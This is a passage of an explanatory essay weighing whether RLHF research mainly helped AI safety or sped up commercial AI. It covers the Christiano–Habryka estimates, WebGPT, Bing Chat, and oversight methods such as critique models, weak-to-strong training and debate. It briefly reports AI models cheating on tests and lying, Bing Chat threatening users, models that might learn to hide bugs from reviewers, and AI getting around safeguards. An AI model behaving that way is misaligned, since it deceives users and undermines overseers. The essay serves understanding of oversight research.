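Later in 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel reminded Christiano that ChatGPT had drawn a great deal of money and talent into AI, and asked why he thought the work had been worth it. Christiano agreed that alignment makes AI more usable. He described the technology as a basket of capabilities that includes the ability to get a system to do what people want, so improving that ability also contributes to AI's other harms. An authoritarian ruler, for example, currently depends on many people's cooperation, but might not if AI systems reliably followed orders.

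Someone who fears AI in general might therefore want less alignment research, but Christiano thought this was a strange place to start cutting. Restricting computing power or capabilities research would also slow AI, without giving up research that reduces the risk of an AI takeover. Overall, he judged that alignment work reduces that risk significantly before it speeds AI up by anything close to a year.

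He was less positive about ChatGPT. He guessed that the attention it brought had been harmful on balance, though he didn't think this was clear. He expected that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a later model would have caused the same shock, leaving less time before truly dangerous systems arrived. Governments had also begun to prepare, and for that reason he thought slowing AI down had become more worthwhile than it was two years earlier, even though he guessed that half or more of a one-year delay would be lost as developers caught up.

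In the interview, Christiano's defence depends partly on how useful it is to prepare for AI in ways other than alignment research. He explained that if lost time for alignment research were the only downside of faster AI, alignment work could never be harmful on balance. But faster AI also leaves less time for laws, institutions and public debate. The more useful that preparation is, the more a safety researcher has to worry about speeding up AI, and he thought it was becoming more useful.

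He does not seem to have changed his mind about the method. In a note he added to his defence long after publishing it, he wrote that RLHF was great and that people overestimated its practical effect compared with other training techniques. He also conceded that his own contribution to the speed of AI progress should not be dismissed as unimportant, though he estimated that it was small. His 2026 warnings about the danger of current AI development are far more urgent, but in them he doesn't withdraw his case for the early research.

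### Why Leike took InstructGPT as good news

Leike puts more weight on how well RLHF worked. He told Filan in 2023 that he began the 2017 project thinking there was a reasonable chance it would fail. The method trained one neural network on the output of another, and a similar arrangement for generating images was notoriously unstable at the time. Reinforcement learning was also unreliable. But the method did well on Atari games and, more importantly to him, in InstructGPT.

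He concluded that alignment was easier than he had thought, and said he would have drawn the opposite conclusion if the first method they seriously tried had failed. He put the chance that some version of his plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. InstructGPT was one reason. He also thought that language models already knew a lot about human values, that researchers could measure their progress, and that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

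The reasoning is sound, but the evidence comes from an easier problem than the one he wanted to solve. Contractors could judge most of InstructGPT's answers, and Leike was clear that RLHF would not work on systems whose output people can't understand. He gave Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours the example of a model that writes code. Developers want it to learn not to write bugs, but human feedback might teach it to avoid only the bugs that people find, and people checking its code couldn't tell the difference. InstructGPT's popularity is weak evidence of which lesson a more capable model would learn.

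Leike also told Wiblin that AI companies were among the best places for alignment research, because they had the newest models, plenty of money and an incentive to spend it on alignment. He took OpenAI's promise of computing power as a sign that the company was serious. His resignation less than a year later and his move to Anthropic suggest that he had lost confidence in OpenAI rather than in doing safety research at AI companies.

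In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He said he had been nervous in early 2025, when heavier use of reinforcement learning produced models that cheated on tests and lied, but that fairly simple changes to training had made newer models much better behaved. He still considered the alignment of superhuman systems unsolved and acknowledged little progress on tasks that are hard to judge. In the essay, he didn't return to the question of whether RLHF was worth its commercial effects.

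Irving has come closest to expressing second thoughts publicly. In 2024 he remarked on the unease of doing safety work inside an AI company, but he did not call such work a mistake. Lowe's objections to preferences are separate from the question of whether developing RLHF did harm. Neither he nor Schulman nor Hilton is known to have published an overall verdict on that question, so it is unclear whether any of the three has changed his mind. The defenders have an interest in thinking well of their own work, though Christiano volunteered several of the best arguments against his.

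### Does inevitability help the defence?

Christiano told Patel that RLHF "was going to happen at some point" and that his work on it mostly made it happen sooner. He contrasted it with his theoretical research at ARC, which he thought was unusual enough that nobody else might do it.

Leike recalled that he, Christiano and Amodei had each come up with the idea for RLHF independently, and that other researchers had tried simpler versions before them. In hindsight, he found it obvious that a company that wants a system humans prefer should train it on human preferences. Christiano said that Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 anyway, and would then have built RLHF or something equally good.

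None of these people was far from the safety field, however. Schulman co-authored the 2016 safety agenda, so his case is weak evidence of what an engineer who had never heard of it would have done. The idea was simple enough that someone else would very probably have had it, but it is unclear whether that would have taken one year or five.

If RLHF was inevitable, its founding authors did less good as well as less harm. Suppose they brought it forward by two years. The difference they made is then whatever those two years added to both commercial AI and safety research. If they brought it forward by only one year, both effects are roughly half as large. A smaller head start makes the dispute less important, but it can't make a harmful project beneficial.

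Amodei gave a product example of this at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. He said that shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. By his account, the delay had real commercial consequences for Anthropic. It didn't prevent the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT. This suggests that a popular chatbot was coming soon whatever any one company did. It is weaker evidence that RLHF was coming either way, since researchers who helped create RLHF worked at both companies.

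Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value. He thought companies would have developed it later, once it did, but that doing it sooner and in a different way could still matter. An early start would help safety researchers, who could move on to the next problem, more than it helped companies. He also thought the team had steered developers towards a cleaner and more flexible method, since a reward model lets them change what they reward. They might otherwise have relied on improvised fixes that offered no such control. Leike made a similar point about the alternatives when he told Wiblin that companies could instead train AI to maximize purchases or attention, which are easier to measure than what people want.

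It is hard to check whether the method's form made a lasting difference, because nobody knows what companies would have built instead. The claim about timing is easier to assess, and Christiano's own miscalculation counts against it. Safety researchers could benefit from an early start only if they could use the extra time, and much of the work he had planned for them turned out to need far larger models. Meanwhile, OpenAI already had a team that knew how to train language models on human feedback when it began selling GPT-3 in 2020.

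## The case that the work mainly sped up commercial AI

Oliver Habryka thinks that this head start did real harm. He runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate among people in AI safety, and challenged Christiano directly when Christiano posted his defence in January 2023. Both men quantified their claims, so readers can see where they disagreed and where they were only measuring different things.

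### A barrier to selling language models

According to Habryka, language models were already capable in 2020, but companies had trouble turning them into products. The biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been controlling them, especially stopping them from saying controversial things. RLHF solved much of that problem because contractors can judge almost any kind of behaviour. Habryka thought getting the same control from example answers alone would have been far more laborious.

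Then ChatGPT appeared, and he thought RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between it and GPT-3. He credited ChatGPT with setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that these effects were worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and that most of this was due to RLHF.

Habryka also rejected the idea that it would have happened anyway. He wrote that GPT-3 had been out for a year and a half before ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half years), and that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system in that time. Anthropic had, but he didn't count it because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The companies that adopted RLHF early were those that employed its developers.

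Habryka had been making this argument for about two years. He recalled defenders of RLHF research answering that if the lack of it were really holding back sales, capabilities researchers would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success makes that answer look weak. He also recalled some of them saying that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that it was inevitable. He admitted that he might be misremembering Christiano's part in those conversations. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually.

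Habryka's case is weakest where he claims that RLHF was the only real difference. ChatGPT also started from a model that Christiano considered significantly more capable than GPT-3, and it learned from dialogue. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

### How many weeks?

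Christiano at first found the $10 billion estimate unreasonable. If one chatbot was responsible for that much investment, he asked, how much should be attributed to GPT-3, to good chips, to Google's decisions and to everything else that affected investment? He thought that estimates this generous for every factor would add up to far more than the amount by which investment could have varied.

He later noticed a flaw in this objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion up or down, because 100 × 10² = 100².

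Habryka defended his figure by guessing at the total:

1. Investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally.
2. This total might vary by about half from year to year, depending on market conditions and on which products took off.
3. Products might explain half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the part that products explain, which he thought reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

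Christiano had not realized how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and clearing that up resolved much of their disagreement. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he would probably accept that percentage. He estimated that such an increase would bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer.

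| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | An extra 2% to 5% of AI investment | One to two weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Implied by Habryka's figures | The part of ChatGPT's effect that came from RLHF, at least half | At least 4 to 8 weeks |

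Christiano's "few days" covers only his own work, which ended almost two years before ChatGPT and included language-model training as well as RLHF. He guessed that this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during it. At 0.3% over four years, that comes to about four days. His estimate does not conflict with Habryka's figures, because Habryka was estimating the effect of a product that many people built.

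They did disagree about ChatGPT. Habryka thought the money it attracted would go much more directly towards very powerful AI than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. That turns Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race and his expectation that the extra money would raise total investment.

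Christiano subtracted the shock he expected GPT-4 would have caused without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, and according to John Schulman's interview with Patel, the model had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT was public. This is good evidence that the shock was coming anyway, but weaker evidence about RLHF. Schulman also said that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the training methods OpenAI had built for following instructions, and without that tuning GPT-4 might have impressed far fewer people.

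The two men disagreed most about RLHF's share of the effect. Habryka put it at half or more. Christiano gave no number, but thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If RLHF's share was, for illustration, a tenth, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would shrink to less than three days, compared with Habryka's minimum of four weeks. How much RLHF sped up AI progress therefore depends heavily on what it added to the product, which is easier to test than the effect of a dollar of investment.

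All of these estimates are guesses, as both men made clear. Another reader thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four big technology companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The reader thought a combined $50 billion was more likely. The $10 billion would then be a fifth of the total, and Christiano's conversion, scaled in proportion, would give 8 to 10 weeks, within Habryka's range. But it is harder to believe that one chatbot raised all AI investment by a fifth, so a smaller total also casts doubt on the $10 billion.

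Even the higher estimates come to only a few months. Habryka was more troubled by the effect on the number of companies competing. He thought Microsoft and Google were much less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both had committed to AI. Someone pointed out, however, that very large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any consumer application before it. Habryka had not expected anything so extreme and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%.

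But he did not blame RLHF for most of the boom. He thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

### What RLHF added to OpenAI's own models

In late 2022 OpenAI was selling two similar models. The older one, text-davinci-002, had only supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI had trained the newer one, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. The newer model came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons of the two and thought the difference was real but modest.

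Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* supplies some figures. The company supplied human feedback to OpenAI and was also advertising the software it used for the tests, so it had an interest in a good result for RLHF. The results were mixed all the same:

| Test | 002, supervised | 003, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 250 restaurant and business reviews by tone, with four examples in the prompt | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
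| The same task with no examples | More than 30% lower than 003 | About as good as 002 with examples |
| Average length of a "one-sentence" summary | 23 words | 42 words |
| Writing a poem that rhymes | Mostly failed | Succeeded |

With examples in the prompt, the older model did slightly better, although a gap of 11 reviews out of 250 could easily be chance. Without examples, the newer model was far better. Scale's staff also compared the models' explanations for their answers and preferred the newer model's about 75% of the time, even though only the older one had an example to follow.

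This gives some support to both Christiano and Habryka. A software developer can put four examples into a prompt once and use them for every customer, so RLHF added little for developers on this task. But people who open a chat page just type a question. For the public, a model that works without examples is a different product, and the public made ChatGPT famous. The newer model also wrote summaries about 65% longer than the older one's, and Scale thought the extra length was usually helpful but sometimes wordy. RLHF may well have caused the increase, since contractors had also preferred longer summaries in 2020.

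The comparison has two further problems. OpenAI warned that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so some of the difference between these two may have nothing to do with reinforcement learning. The older model was also trained with human feedback. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post about OpenAI's description of its models, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate human-written answers and model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7.

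That procedure has no reward model, so it isn't RLHF, but it depends on managing contractors and getting reliable judgements from them, which the Reflection team had spent years learning to do. A comparison between 002 and 003 can at most show what the reward model and the reinforcement learning added, and the whole programme of collecting human judgements was worth more than that.

Schulman's account falls between Habryka's and Christiano's. Patel asked him whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that training once on human-written conversations would not have been enough, because it is hard for a model to match human writing perfectly, however good the writing is. But a developer could have had people edit the model's replies, trained it on the edited versions and repeated the process. He thought this approach, which he said looked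 "a bit more like RL", would have taken real work but come "pretty close" to ChatGPT.

He also said the conversational format mattered for a reason that had little to do with the algorithm. OpenAI's earlier models had to complete text helpfully, which confused both the models and the people labelling the data. Everyone had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so contractors found conversations easier to judge, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality.

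If Schulman is right, Christiano was too quick to say that imitating good dialogues would have worked as well as reinforcement learning, because one round of imitation would not have. But Habryka overstated how much depended on reinforcement learning, because a determined company could have made something like ChatGPT without it if the company kept paying people to correct the model's own output.

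### The argument over Bing

Habryka thought the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 was a better test. It ran on an early version of GPT-4 and soon began threatening and insulting users. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger (2023) collected examples that he considered worse than anything he had seen people trick ChatGPT into saying.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had rushed the Bing chatbot out with supervised training alone, perhaps because OpenAI would not share the data it had gathered from users. Microsoft's fullest technical description did not mention RLHF, and a Microsoft manager who regularly corrected false claims online did not dispute Gwern's guess. If Gwern was right, the Bing chatbot had a stronger model than ChatGPT, lacked RLHF and behaved much worse. Habryka concluded that RLHF made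 the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use it to fix the chatbot's behavior.

But other explanations fit the same behaviour. Hubinger suggested that such faults might be harder to remove from larger models, in which case the stronger model itself was the cause. An article in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft might have tried to apply its existing RLHF training to a newer model and found that it didn't work. Someone else in the discussion with Habryka thought the supervised training had been bad. The chatbot often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, even though they also lacked RLHF.

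Later reports did not settle the matter. Journalists found that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers. This supports Gwern's view that the release was rushed, but it doesn't show which kind of training was missing. Another account of Microsoft's work mentioned RLHF. Gwern did not believe it because the chatbot didn't behave like a model that had been through RLHF, but that reasoning assumes part of what Habryka wanted to prove.

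The Bing case shows that a company's reputation depends on the worst things its chatbot says when people try to provoke it. Tests like Scale's don't measure this, and two models that are almost equally good at sorting reviews may differ greatly in how they respond to provocation. This makes Habryka's claim about control more plausible. But he goes too far in calling the Bing chatbot "economically unviable", since Microsoft kept it running with restrictions that included a limit on the length of conversations.

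### What companies have used since

If imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, companies would probably have dropped RLHF once they had alternatives. According to Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), the standard recipe in 2022 and 2023 was the three-step InstructGPT sequence. By 2024, developers who published their methods were often using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Companies that kept their methods secret were using many stages of RLHF.

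Companies that could have switched to something simpler kept paying for RLHF, which suggests it was worth having. DPO's popularity suggests that the human comparisons were harder to replace than the algorithm that learned from them.

In 2025 developers shifted their emphasis to rewards that a computer can check. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, so no contractor has to judge which answer is better. Lambert and Timbers credit DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, with making large-scale reinforcement learning central to training. By 2026, developers were training many specialist models and then using them all to teach a single model.

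Each kind of training seems to contribute something different. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* explains that initial training on text gives a model its knowledge and fluency, and that supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Human preferences remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or clarity. Rewards based on automatic checks improve performance on problems with a right answer.

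This matters for Habryka's case in two ways. Getting GPT-3 to answer a question at all, the most basic change that made it usable, doesn't require RLHF. And a growing part of recent models' value, such as their ability to write working code, comes from reinforcement learning that makes little use of human preferences. One could still argue that companies first learned how to do reinforcement learning on language models through RLHF. That would make its commercial influence larger than ChatGPT alone suggests, but a list of recipes can't show how much of this knowledge carried over from one method to the other.

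Schulman told Patel that post-training accounted for most of the roughly 100 points GPT-4's rating had gained in public chatbot comparisons since its release. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means that people prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. The gain came from more and better data, repeated rounds of release and feedback, and new kinds of annotation, so RLHF accounts for only part of it.

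### Would somebody else have built it?

Habryka said that he would be more impressed by RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's group. There were some in academic research. The 2017 paper acknowledged a long line of earlier work on learning from people's ratings and rankings. It described its algorithm as following the same basic approach as 2012 and 2014 papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues. Akrour's experiments used much simpler tasks, and the 2017 team said its new contribution was making the approach work with deep neural networks.

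Researchers outside the group also applied the idea to language. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first language paper, Florian Böhm and colleagues, several of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published a summarizer trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was learned from people's ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. In 2020, the Reflection team cited this work as among the most closely related to its own.

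The companies look much less independent. Four early assistants trained with human feedback were WebGPT and InstructGPT at OpenAI, Anthropic's first assistant, and DeepMind's Sparrow. The paper describing each one has at least one of the 29 founding authors. Sparrow came from a rival company, but it should not count as an independent invention, because Irving had already started OpenAI's language work before he helped build Sparrow, and DeepMind had been one of the two partners in the original 2017 collaboration.

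Google's chatbots are a better comparison. Schulman told Patel that Google had published research on Meena and LaMDA before ChatGPT. He thought they were very good at conversation, but their published examples mostly showed them playing characters for fun. He contrasted this with an assistant that could help him rewrite his code. People outside the group were clearly building chatbots, but LaMDA did not use RLHF.

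The idea was available to anyone who read the research. OpenAI combined it with very large models, a trained workforce of contractors and a product to sell. Another company might have needed several years to do the same.

The lack of other RLHF teams before ChatGPT is ambiguous evidence, because OpenAI had published its methods. A company that saw no immediate use for them could wait and copy them later, as many did after ChatGPT. Christiano thought if others had never adopted RLHF, it would have been because some cruder method worked just as well.

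Christiano also believed that Schulman would have built it anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and would probably have left it alone if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing a barrier to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman recalled that GPT-3 led him and his team to change direction, which supports Christiano on the timing. Schulman did not say what he would have done if Christiano's team had never existed.

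### WebGPT

Habryka and Christiano had clashed over WebGPT before ChatGPT existed. WebGPT, from late 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and citing the pages it used. Jacob Hilton led the project at OpenAI, which trained the model with human feedback. In August 2022, after Hilton had listed WebGPT as alignment research, Habryka said it had no obvious relevance to safety and, judged by its likely effects, was one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on. He also thought InstructGPT was almost entirely capabilities research. Hilton had counted about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, but Habryka thought the equivalent of about ten people were doing safety work.

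Hilton had already explained his reasons in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022), which proposed building language models that would be as useful as their competitors but would rarely state a "negligent falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that the model should have been able to recognize as such. He chose this kind of error because it is a clear failure of alignment. A model that makes a false statement it could have avoided is doing something its developers don't want.

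He also set a tentative standard. In ordinary use, 99.9% of the statements a model makes without expressing doubt should not be negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to make it state one in a ten-exchange conversation.

WebGPT was an early attempt at this. Its citations made it easier for people to check its answers, and *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an explainer for newcomers, described it as a model "whose lies can be caught". Hilton also saw signs that simply training for human approval was starting to fail on the task. He considered this an advantage, because it gave researchers a practical reason to try more sophisticated supervision, such as having a model criticize its own answers or debate them.

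He had anticipated most of the objections:

- **Somebody would do it anyway.** He thought a version built purely for capabilities would have made much less use of human feedback.
- **Truthful models are worth more money, so they encourage investment.** He didn't think this was a major concern, but said it called for special care over what to publish and release.
- **It is dangerous to let a model act on the internet.** He thought access would have to be extremely restricted before it made models much safer, and that it was better to discover problems while the stakes were low. He wanted people to think carefully before training models on tasks that require them to change things in the outside world.

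Habryka was not persuaded on the last point. He described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", with very few safeguards, since the model could follow any link on the pages it visited. He expected the project mainly to lead other people to build more AI systems that use a web browser, and named a start-up, Adept, that seemed to be doing so. Christiano answered that an AI dangerous enough to need such safeguards would probably get around them, and that the direct risk from WebGPT was tiny compared with the risk from training more powerful models. When Habryka raised indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI to succeed, Christiano agreed that WebGPT's share of the harm would be closer to its share of OpenAI's work. Habryka put that share at 4% or 5% of the research staff.

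Habryka had written that people were working on WebGPT and InstructGPT mainly to improve capabilities. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, objected that Habryka couldn't know that and was being uncharitable. Habryka acknowledged that he was surprised to learn how many of those involved cared mainly about safety, and said he would be more hesitant to judge people's motives. He still thought that what people at OpenAI wanted would matter a great deal once they controlled very powerful AI.

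Hilton's aims seem clear from what he wrote before the dispute began, but the project's later history supports Habryka's view of its effects. Schulman told Patel that working on WebGPT had convinced the team that question answering belongs in a conversation, because users want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs clarification. The team therefore made the next version a chat assistant, which became ChatGPT. In January 2022, Hilton had planned an assistant that would exchange text messages with users and attempt any reasonable task. By the end of the year, ChatGPT matched that description but fell far short of his standard for truthfulness. The team had also built in web browsing, but played it down before the release because the model already had so much knowledge, and the first public version answered without citing any pages.

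## Whether the work delivered the safety research it was meant to enable

Christiano defended RLHF partly as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. Researchers have been working on the next steps since 2020 and now have several methods that help people or weaker models catch mistakes. The gains are mostly modest, and some of the methods needed RLHF much less than Christiano's argument suggests.

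### Summaries of books the judges hadn't read

The Reflection team's first harder task was to summarize whole novels. Judging such a summary normally means reading the book. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that this would make each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. The team's software instead cut the book into short passages. GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At every stage, contractors worked with a text short enough to read. They wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to provide data for RLHF.

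The team tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two contractors read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

Splitting up a task makes each piece easy to check, but the design's main weakness is that people can approve every piece and still miss an error in the whole. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. A contractor judging the next stage up would see only the summaries from the stage below, so they could not notice the mistake. Training on the later stages also went badly, and the last large model that the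 team trained on all of them was noticeably worse than the one before.

The project also compared RLHF with imitation more fairly than the team was able to in 2020. This time the same trained contractors wrote the examples and made the comparisons. On short passages, a model trained with RLHF on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 examples. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 examples, and each comparison took a third as long to collect as an example. Christiano, a co-author, wrote in 2023 that imitation worked nearly as well, but at least on this task, that was true only when the team had little data.

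### Models that find faults

A model can also help a judge by pointing out what is wrong with an answer, since checking a reported fault is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize short summaries that answered a question about a text. One answer described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

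Contractors who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to fault, but they also wrote more helpful critiques, which is encouraging for supervising stronger systems this way.

However, the models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed without writing a critique that identified the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. A person relying on the critiques would therefore miss some problems the model could detect. This is one of the failures Christiano most wanted researchers to work on.

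OpenAI then tried critiques on computer code, using material from its own training work. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, which gave the team data for a reward model. The team used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that scored well.

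On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, but it reported many more bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

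McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it flagged a problem, they asked a person to look again. In 24% of those cases, the person found the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique. The two groups may not be comparable, because the first contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Either way, ChatGPT's training data included top marks that contractors had given to some faulty answers.

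### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Leike and Wu also worked on weak-to-strong generalization, the attempt to get a strong model to outdo the weaker supervisor that trains it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. They measured success as the share of the gap that the large model closed:

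performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On 22 standard language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. The researchers also tried rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where they differed from the supervisor's labels. With the largest model and the smallest supervisor, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

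The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability. They also warned that even the better results could be too optimistic, because future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than their large models imitated the small model's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later found similar limits in theory. The supervisor still has to be fairly accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and too much training on its labels makes the student copy its errors.

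### Debate after eight years

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a judge who couldn't answer a question alone could still tell which of two AI systems had the better argument.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) studied how often supervision succeeds when the supervised system is stronger than its supervisor. The study compared their strength using Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. At a 400-point gap, supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, including one about hidden flaws in code. These rates fell further as the supervised system grew stronger.

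Debate could improve RLHF by giving a weak judge better grounds for its ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model argued for its own solution with no critic.

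Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairs and made no difference in the other two. It mostly helped by stopping judges from approving wrong answers, which is especially useful in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. But it worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

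Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. Much of debate's value, at least for judging answers, may therefore come from critique, the simpler method Saunders and colleagues tested in 2022.

People seem to gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read an AI debate about them, and choose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only 7.6 points better than guessing. Pooling several people's answers by weighted vote brought accuracy to 65.3%. A single AI adviser, which the researchers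 used to represent RLHF, made no significant difference.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These results matter because companies have a financial reason to replace human judges with AI ones.

The choice of human judge matters too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people assess claims about COVID-19 better than a single adviser did, but people who already held mainstream beliefs gained most. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed human judges' written reasons for their decisions and found that no style of reasoning protected them from the biases under study, although the sample was small.

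Irving has continued to work on the theory. A dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into so many parts that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty one, a problem that arose in earlier experiments with people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes that one AI break a claim into parts while the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first AI can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that part. The proposal is theoretical and relies on an assumption about how stable the arguments are.

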